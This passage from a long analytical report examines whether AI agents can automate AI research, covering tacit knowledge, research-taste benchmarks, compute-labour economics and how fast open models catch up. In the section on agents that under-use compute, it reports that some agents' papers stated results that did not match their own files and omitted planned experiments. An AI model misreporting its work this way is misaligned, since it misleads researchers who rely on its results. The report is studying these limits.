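- **Data mixtures.** The best balance of web text, code and papers for a small model may not be the best for a large one, and nobody can afford to try a dozen mixtures at full size.

The two researchers who invented the skipping rule would face all of this if they tried it on a model a hundred times larger. If the error rose sharply in the third week, they would have to decide whether the rule had caused it, and their small experiments wouldn't help them much.

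Practitioners do write down some of this know-how. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with the logbook its engineers kept while training it on 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they replaced more than 100 machines. When the error shot up, they went back to an earlier copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. They also tried a different optimizer in the middle of the run, but it didn't help, so they switched back.

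Hugging Face's playbook explains the problem that made the company restart its main training run for SmolLM3. The team had split parts of the model across several chips, and a bug made those chips start from the same random numbers. Training looked normal, but the model did worse on tests than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team suspected the splitting because the smaller model hadn't needed it. Before the playbook appeared, only people who had run into this bug would have known to look for it, but now a model can learn about it from text.

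Software makes some know-how unnecessary. Collins observed that difficult experiments often become routine once somebody packages them as equipment that anyone can switch on. Raff had unusual success reproducing papers that needed a graphics chip, and he thought the reason might be PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software libraries that handle much of the difficult programming. Engineers once had to know how to split a model across chips, but now they can often use a library that does it.

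These logs and libraries still cover only part of what an experienced engineer knows. A logbook mostly contains what broke and what the team did about it, and rarely mentions the problems that somebody avoided. OPT-175B is four years old, and SmolLM3 is fairly small. The companies that train the largest models publish much less about how they do it.

### What researchers say about their own work

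Interviews can capture some of the knowledge that papers leave out. For the Epoch AI study *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four had worked on leading companies' large language models or on major open-source models. Owen asked what they did all day, which parts AI might automate within five years, and how to test whether AI systems could do those parts.

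Several practitioners described work that papers don't record. One said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters. Another had worked out the hidden design of AI chips to write faster code for them. A third painstakingly kept a spreadsheet to organise training jobs. Owen concluded that models' training data lacked such details, but that it was unclear whether this would be a major obstacle to automation.

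The eight participants disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected AI to take over a large share of engineering within five years, with agents writing and running experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. Two expected AI to help mainly with routine programming, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. All eight thought AI would automate coding and debugging before it could come up with hypotheses or analyse results. One of them doubted that these tasks can be separated so neatly, arguing that writing the code yourself is how you notice the decisions that later explain a strange result.

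The two optimists came closest on coding. By 2026, agents were running small experiments from plain-language descriptions, three years before the optimists' deadline. The prediction that judgement would come later has held up better, as the shadow evaluations suggest.

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the broader question of what stands in the way of automating most intellectual work. It draws on interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, a literature review and an internal workshop. AISI concluded that, as of September 2025, AI systems did poorly at certain types of task, weren't reliable or adaptable enough, and had little capacity for original insight. It was uncertain how much of the remaining progress would need new research ideas and how much would come from more computing power. The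 paper's summary doesn't list unwritten know-how as a separate barrier, although poor adaptability could be one result of lacking it. The finding about original insight is already out of date in mathematics.

Neither study measured anyone's work directly. Interviews are good at uncovering knowledge that people have but haven't published, but bad at uncovering what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge, which people can't report because they don't know they have it.

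### Learning judgement by practice

Even if papers don't contain an experienced researcher's judgement, an AI system might develop its own by running experiments. *TasteVal* tests part of this judgement by measuring how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for every model and reports back, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison much. The eight tasks include choosing training data, pretraining small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100.

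The team recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and took the best human attempt as the standard. The experts used the same coding agent but had no AI help with the thinking, and the team paid them to read up on the subject for 4–16 hours beforehand. The main measure is how efficiently a researcher uses experiment compute, the computing power spent trying out ideas. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

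By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

So models now match or beat good researchers at a skill that papers don't teach directly. This is strong evidence against the view that experimental judgement needs a human apprenticeship. The test doesn't show how the models acquired the skill, though. They may have got it from reading, from practising on automatically graded tasks, or from general improvement.

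TasteVal's tasks leave out some of the situations in which experience matters most. Each task has a fast, reliable score and needs only a single chip. The team also hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that the model had to devise its own measure of progress, and Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison could also make the model look worse than it is, because the experts had been able to see their scores. But real projects often have no such score. For example, researchers may have to judge whether a saving on a small model will hold at full size. TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one worth solving.

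Some of the models' remaining weaknesses have little to do with tacit knowledge. In the attempts the team reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point, although textbooks explain why this matters and the model could certainly explain it too.

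Reilly, Damon and McKinnon's *LabBench* (2026) reports a similar result in biology. Their company, Gamow Labs, gave agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 40% of the criteria, which the company based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints improved the agents' choices, so they apparently had the relevant knowledge but didn't see that it applied. The test has only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one.

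The models' lack of invention should be judged against the experts' submissions in TasteVal, which contained no invented components either. Working within 40 hours on one chip, the experts combined published techniques in about 72% of their submissions, followed an existing recipe in 20% and changed a technique's structure in 8%.

### Learning judgement from papers

AI systems might also learn by example from published papers how to choose which problem to work on and which approach to try, since the papers contain millions of ideas that somebody thought worth pursuing. TasteVal leaves out this part of research taste.

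In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models read literature from 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas. They then checked how well the proposals matched papers from 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at arriving at the same ideas. The models picked up the field's topics and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to take.

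A model's proposals might differ from the field's ideas because the model's ideas are better. To check, the team asked experts to review the proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in the experts' estimates of how likely they were to succeed. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. Nobody ran the experiments, so this is still expert opinion, but it suggests that models learn from the literature what a field works on better than they learn which specific approaches will work.

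Judging other people's proposals is hard for models too. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals where experienced researchers agreed on which was better. Other researchers agree with those verdicts about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest, while guessing would give 50%. Another project, *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, reached the conclusion in its title after asking models to predict which of 200 papers from early 2024 would gain citations fastest. But citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, and a paper on a fashionable subject can collect many without its idea being especially good.

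In political science, too, models seem to have learned how to investigate questions before learning which ones are worth asking. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

These tests mostly measure what models learned from general training. Training aimed at judgement can do better, as Lu and colleagues found with the small model they trained in *Scientist World*. That model learned what worked from records of new experiments that weren't in the papers. In this way, an AI system could acquire know-how that no researcher had written down.

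Practice like this depends on experiments that need little compute. A model can learn from thousands of small experiments which minor changes help, but it can't get that much practice with what goes wrong in the third week of a run on a thousand chips. Even the companies that do such runs have only a limited number to learn from.

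## How far computing power limits what published ideas can do

An agent can read about a method in seconds, but it needs computing power to test whether the method helps a particular model. If it already has more published ideas than it can test, another paper won't speed up its research much.

### Testing an idea at several sizes

A careful company would test the skipping rule on models ten and then a hundred times larger than the original ones before using it in an expensive run, because a gain at one size can shrink, vanish or grow at another.

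Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest ones, including Muon, trained the smallest models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, but the largest only 1.1 times as fast. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse late in a run, so a researcher who stops tests early to save compute may choose the wrong one. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that some optimizers that use only the direction of each adjustment, and not its size, beat AdamW on small models when each training step covered a lot of text. They lost that advantage on a model with 720 million parameters.

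Other ideas look unimpressive until the model is large. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule, known as Chinchilla, which puts more of the budget into text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that the older rule wastes more compute as models grow. Someone comparing them only on small models would have seen little reason to switch.

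Companies spend heavily on tests like these. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Not all of the rest went to experiments, because some paid for generating artificial training data and for training models that the companies never released. But a paper that reports a large test lets its readers learn the result without paying for the run.

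### Can more research labour replace compute?

Extra researchers can get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments, or by working out from small runs what would happen in large ones. But if every good idea eventually needs an expensive test, extra researchers mostly produce a longer list of untested ideas. Economists describe the difference with a standard formula, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research:

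F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is effective research effort, or how much research gets done in a given time.
- K is the amount of research compute.
- L is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight compute has relative to labour.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%.

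When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the whole project. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input and gives them equal weight, so that γ is 0.5 and F is 1. Agents then raise its research labour tenfold, while its compute stays the same. If substitution is easy, with σ = 2, the exponents inside the brackets are ½ and the one outside is 2:

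F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

If substitution is poor, with σ = 0.5, all of the exponents are −1:

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

The difference grows as the company adds labour. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises about 266-fold in the first case and still doesn't quite double in the second.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
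|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row for 0.83 shows that complements don't always impose a tight limit. Tom Davidson, who models the effects of automating AI research, discusses this case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Even if unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about 30-fold, the limit would matter little until progress was already extremely fast.

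Increasing research effort can also speed up progress by a smaller factor than the increase in effort. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate of θA^φF^λ, where θ is a constant, A is the current quality of the algorithms and F is research effort. The exponent φ reflects whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower the more that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, the 4.3-fold rise in effort makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, and the 1.8-fold rise makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

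### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. The size of that shift gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would mean labour is a good substitute for compute.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even though computing got cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. In the worked case, ten times as much labour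 multiplies research effort by 4.6 under the first estimate but adds nothing if σ is zero.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant fraction wouldn't affect their estimates of σ, but if the fraction changed over time, both could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. When they calculated the price of compute another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements.

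Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of automated research, leaves limits on experiment compute to future work. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that running experiments is the best way to make progress in this debate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, using agents instead of people to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

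*TasteVal* gives some direct evidence of substitution in small projects, since Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experiment compute as the best human experts. But this may not hold for experiments near frontier size.

Better algorithms could also ease a shortage of compute. A compute multiplier is an improvement that gives the same model quality for less compute. With a 4x multiplier, a company needs a quarter as much compute for each test, so it can run four times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, though, because the company will use the same multiplier to make its largest models better, and an experiment near that new frontier will need as much compute as before.

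In practice, compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But a company that automates its research has to divide its chips between running the agents and running the agents' experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

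### Limits on working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, a company couldn't run all of its experiments at once, because researchers need the results of some before they can design others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that models of automated research leave out part of this problem. Under a formula like Whitfill and Wu's, doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers are already at work. Trammell thinks that only so much research effort can be useful at any given time. In his example, a robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers it hired, because they would need several rounds of designing and testing improvements.

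The skipping project had rounds like this too. If each test took a day and a half, as Hugging Face's standard test did, the researchers could have tested all twelve thresholds at once in a day and a half instead of 18 days. But they couldn't have amended the rule until they had seen the first version fail and looked at the junk. Four rounds that each depend on the one before would take six days with any number of chips, and only faster chips or shorter tests would reduce that.

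Large numbers of agents also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell notes that copies of one model share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments, nearly every model, even from different developers, found the same winning ideas, which gives this concern some support. In some ways, though, agents are easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy needs no training and can read every other agent's code and logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit.

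He describes three possible outcomes, depending on how fast the tools for dividing up and coordinating research improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology being researched, progress accelerates, but less quickly.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

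Nobody knows which of these applies to AI research, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination software changes that.

### What past advances needed

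Past progress in language models depended heavily on compute. One study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given quality of language model by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to trace this reduction to particular innovations by training small models with and without various improvements and comparing transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced.

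At small sizes, the team could find only a fraction of the gain. The improvements they tested made training less than ten times as efficient in total, and including others they estimated from the literature still left the total under 100 times. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the team measured 7.9-fold when they combined the improvements. An agent therefore can't assume it will get the full savings reported in ten papers when it combines their methods, so it has to test the combination too.

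Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. To reach a fairly undemanding level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. For a harder level, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues projected this trend to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023:

| Change | Projected saving in 2023 |
|---|---|
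| LSTM to transformer | 352x |
| Older budget rule to Chinchilla | 3.7x |
| All other changes counted | 2.6x |
| Together | About 3,360x |

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply. The projection extends far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. It is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, a gap that better training data or many small innovations might explain. The study stops at 2023 and doesn't cover the newer training methods that teach models to reason.

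Both innovations were published, which supports the claim that the public record contains the most important ideas. The results fit less well with the view that progress comes mostly from small adjustments that add up. An agent might have found the transformer by recombining older parts, but whether it kept the design would have depended on how large a model it had the computing power to test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some innovations may help only large models and even make small ones worse.

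Readers with few chips also benefited much less from these publications. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in total for training runs a million times smaller than those of 2023.

Developing the innovations took much less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open-weight models at release, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half also needed no more hardware than eight H100 GPUs. The transformer's inventors used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

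Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they only rearranged a calculation to run faster without changing its result. Some of these, such as methods for splitting a model across many chips, still needed a lot of hardware to test.

These figures leave out much of the compute that the research used. Barnett couldn't count failed experiments or innovations that companies kept private, and he didn't include later tests at larger sizes. On the other hand, the original researchers could probably have managed with less compute if they had needed to. For innovations that required training, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 a typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, which is more than most university groups can get but far less than a frontier training run uses.

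### Muon, from a contest to large models

Muon is an example of how a public idea developed with little computing power can reach large models. AdamW adjusts each of a model's parameters more or less separately. Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters together and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. The programmer varunneal, who has written about improvements to Muon, says it was developed in the NanoGPT speedrun. Keller Jordan and six others described it in a 2024 blog post and released the code. According to the software's *Muon optimizer* page, it improved the speed record for training a small GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35.

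Jordan's group had tested Muon on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but its advantage might still have faded in much larger ones. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, paid for the larger test. According to *MuonAll* (2025), it used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot had to add weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters from growing too large, and carefully adjust the size of each update. It published both changes and released the model.

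Others then used Muon for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. PyTorch now includes it, with Moonshot's adjustment as an option. An agent can now get the method, the changes for large models and working code without running any of the original tests.

Muon succeeded, but its early gain shrank in larger models. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup from the fastest optimizers fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. That still saves about 9% of the compute, which is worth having in an expensive run, but it is much less than the contest result suggested. Larger models also bring new engineering problems. *Dion* (2025) considers using Muon to train a model with 405 billion parameters across thousands of chips. In theory, Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation. But the version available at the time made many of the chips repeat the same calculation, and dividing the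 work better would require sending much more data between them.

### Agents that don't use the compute they have

Most agents in current tests don't fail for lack of compute. In RECLAIM, failed attempts left most of the compute budget unused, and in InnovationEval, agents with 3,000 GPU-hours each used some of that time on almost identical runs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of better hardware.

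Three agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, were given short guidelines and 13 computer science topics. Each agent worked on each topic three times, choosing an idea, running the experiments and writing a paper. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. The main weakness was the experiments. About half of the papers relied on too little evidence, such as a single small dataset or one random starting point, and nearly a quarter left out experiments that the agent had planned. The reported results didn't match the agent's own files in 5% of the GPT-5.4 agent's papers and 77% of the Kimi agent's. The Kimi agent worked for about four hours per paper, compared with 13 for the Claude agent.

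The team then repeated the eight topics that needed AI chips with only the GPT-5.4 agent, replacing an older chip, the A6000, with the much faster H100. The paper gives the number of H100s as one in one place and eight in another. AI reviewers that could inspect the agent's code and results gave the new papers an average of 4.26 out of 10, compared with 4.51 before. This small drop could easily be chance, but the scores should have risen noticeably if lack of compute had been the main problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent's limited ability to design experiments held it back.

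*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) points to another weakness that more chips wouldn't fix. It compares 456 attempts by agents with 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks. Given comparable background material, the agents often failed to reach the researchers' key decisions. A different decision isn't necessarily worse, so this is weaker evidence than a failed experiment.

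The hardware test is also limited because the agents were looking for small projects. Zhang and colleagues told them to choose ideas they could test with the resources they had, and gave needing 100 AI chips as an example of what makes an idea bad. Faster chips didn't improve those small projects, but the test can't show whether agents trying to improve a frontier model would benefit from far more compute.

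### Why the limit changes near the frontier

An agent running a small experiment usually has enough compute to repeat a run, try another dataset or start again. If it fails to do these things when they are needed, the problem is its judgement or persistence. As agents get better at choosing and checking experiments, they will use more of the compute they have, and compute may become the main limit.

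Near the frontier, even a perfect experimenter can run only a few tests. Suppose a company has nine times as much compute for experiments as for its final training run, which is roughly OpenAI's 2024 ratio if all of its other research spending counts as experiments. The company can run nine tests at full size, or 900 at a hundredth of the size. If small tests predicted full-size results perfectly, 900 would be plenty for a good agent. Otherwise, the company would have to use more of its compute for large tests. Ten times as many agents could suggest ten times as many ideas, but the company would still have compute for the same number of tests.

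Progress may therefore be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where checking an improvement takes little computing power, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs. Some of these easily checked improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that use. Agents could make such gains quickly and then slow down when the remaining ideas need large tests.

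How much a new paper helps in this situation depends on how its idea was tested. If the skipping paper reports only small experiments, it adds one more idea to the 200 that an agent has yet to test. If it also reports results on a very large model, the agent can try the rule first if it saved a fifth of the compute there, or drop it if the saving vanished. Only a few companies can afford tests that large, and those companies have also become the most guarded about their methods.

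## What companies keep private and how quickly others catch up

For about a decade, big technology companies usually published their AI research. According to the news outlet Semafor, they recruited academics from universities partly by promising to let them keep publishing. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and AI research became the basis of a very large business. By February 2024, the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret, and some employees had to stop publishing papers.

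If the best methods are now secret, an AI system that learns only from public text will lack some of the knowledge it needs for frontier research. This matters less if the methods don't stay secret for long, and other companies may discover or copy them within months.

### What the leading companies publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, that the company had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the changes as stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Generative AI papers that DeepMind considers "strategic" have to wait six months before publication, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers also often have to persuade several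 colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that early decisions save researchers from writing papers they can't release, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us. Both accounts can be true, because hundreds of papers a year could still leave out the few methods that rivals most want. Researchers who expect a refusal may also never write the paper, whereas an embargo would only delay it.

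Counts of conference papers suggest a wider but modest retreat from publishing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that at five AI conferences, the share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024, though it was still higher than in 2014. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers had fallen by 14% since 2020, even as other researchers engaged with those papers more.

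Company papers have also become better documented than academic ones. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* offers one possible explanation, which is that companies still submit essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. If so, an agent reading these papers gets clearer instructions, but for methods that matter less to the companies' products.

Counts of papers also leave out the many blog posts, code releases and model weights that machine learning researchers publish. The Muon optimizer, for example, first appeared as a blog post with code. So when companies publish fewer papers, the total amount they share may fall by less than the paper count does.

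Companies are also disclosing less about the models they sell, such as what data they trained them on. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a study that found that the industry withholds key information, and Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, also found that disclosure is falling. This secrecy is different from not publishing papers, because a company can publish many papers on new methods without revealing which ones it used in its latest model. Readers then have to test them all to find out.

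Chinese companies tend to publish more. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks companies by papers at leading AI conferences and puts five Chinese companies in the top ten, led by Alibaba with 544 papers and Tencent with 203. Google has only 57. But Google's DeepMind says it publishes hundreds of papers a year, so the ranking must miss most of Google's work and is weak evidence about which companies are most open.

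The evidence from released models is stronger. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace the Chinese turn to open weights to late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and, a month later, ChatGPT appeared. Chinese companies rushed to build their own models, and open-weight ones soon dominated. Some of these companies also publish their methods, as Moonshot did with its changes to Muon. So a method that one company keeps secret can still become public if another company works it out and publishes it.

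### Compute multipliers

In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and released a video for investors. The programmer Willison (2026) transcribed the part in which Tom Brown, a co-founder who runs the company's computing, explains why compute multipliers, which give the same model quality for less compute, matter to the business. Brown multiplies them by the company's actual computing capacity to get what he calls total effective compute:

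effective compute = physical compute × compute multipliers

In Brown's example, a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train. A 4x multiplier cuts this to 25 units. The company could instead use all 100 units to train a more intelligent model that would previously have needed 400.

The invented skipping rule saves a fifth of the compute, so its multiplier is 100 / 80 = 1.25. If it worked equally well alongside the 4x multiplier, the combined multiplier would be 4 × 1.25 = 5, and the original model would need 20 units of compute instead of 100.

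Brown told investors that multipliers stack in this way and give Anthropic an advantage that is "hard to replicate", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Stacking is also less reliable than the formula implies. When Gundlach and colleagues combined published improvements, the total gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains. However, they tested small models, and Anthropic chooses its multipliers to work together on large ones.

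Some multipliers might be hard to copy. A rival who hears about the skipping rule may not know that it works only on carefully cleaned text. If the rule helps only very large models, the rival also has to pay for a large test before relying on it. Other multipliers are probably easy to rediscover, since many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took little compute to develop, and different models in Prime Intellect's experiments arrived at the same ideas.

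A company can stay ahead even if all of its secrets eventually get out. Suppose a leader makes one discovery a month that multiplies its effective compute by 1.25, and each discovery takes four months to reach a rival with the same number of chips. After a year, the leader has twelve discoveries and the rival has eight. If the gains multiply fully, the leader has 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times as much effective compute as the rival. It will keep that advantage for as long as it keeps making discoveries at this rate.

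Brown also said that Claude will be able to discover multipliers entirely by itself, so their number will grow faster and faster. This is a forecast, but the company is relying on it. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't. A company with this plan has a strong reason not to publish what its agents discover. If agents inside such companies do a growing share of the world's AI research, a smaller share of the results will be published.

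### How far behind the open models are

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of four months, or 8 points. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

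Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6. The closed model GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored 159.4. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5, a closed model released eight months earlier, in August 2025 (150.0), but not Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, in November 2025 (153.5).

Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Its main estimate uses a lenient test. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch instead requires the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rises to six months.

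Open models may be more than six months behind the frontier. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

Newer estimates of the lag are higher, but each covers a single skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In September the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. These tests are too narrow to replace the overall figure of four months, and they don't prove that the gap has widened since May. Epoch AI's comparison by country found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average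 of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

It is surprising that the lag is this short, because the followers have so much less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. Epoch's estimates for individual models show a similar difference:

| Model | Released | Estimated calculations in training | Index score |
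|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and Kimi's score may overstate its ability if Moonshot optimized for public benchmarks, but these caveats are unlikely to account for the whole elevenfold difference. Moonshot either had large compute multipliers of its own, saved compute by learning from other companies' models, or did both. Anthropic's multipliers may still be hard to replicate individually, but a company without them can evidently get close to the same results.

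### Four ways to catch up

Suppose a leading company uses the skipping rule in a new model and tells nobody. Four months later a follower releases an open-weight model with the same score. The follower could have caught up in several ways:

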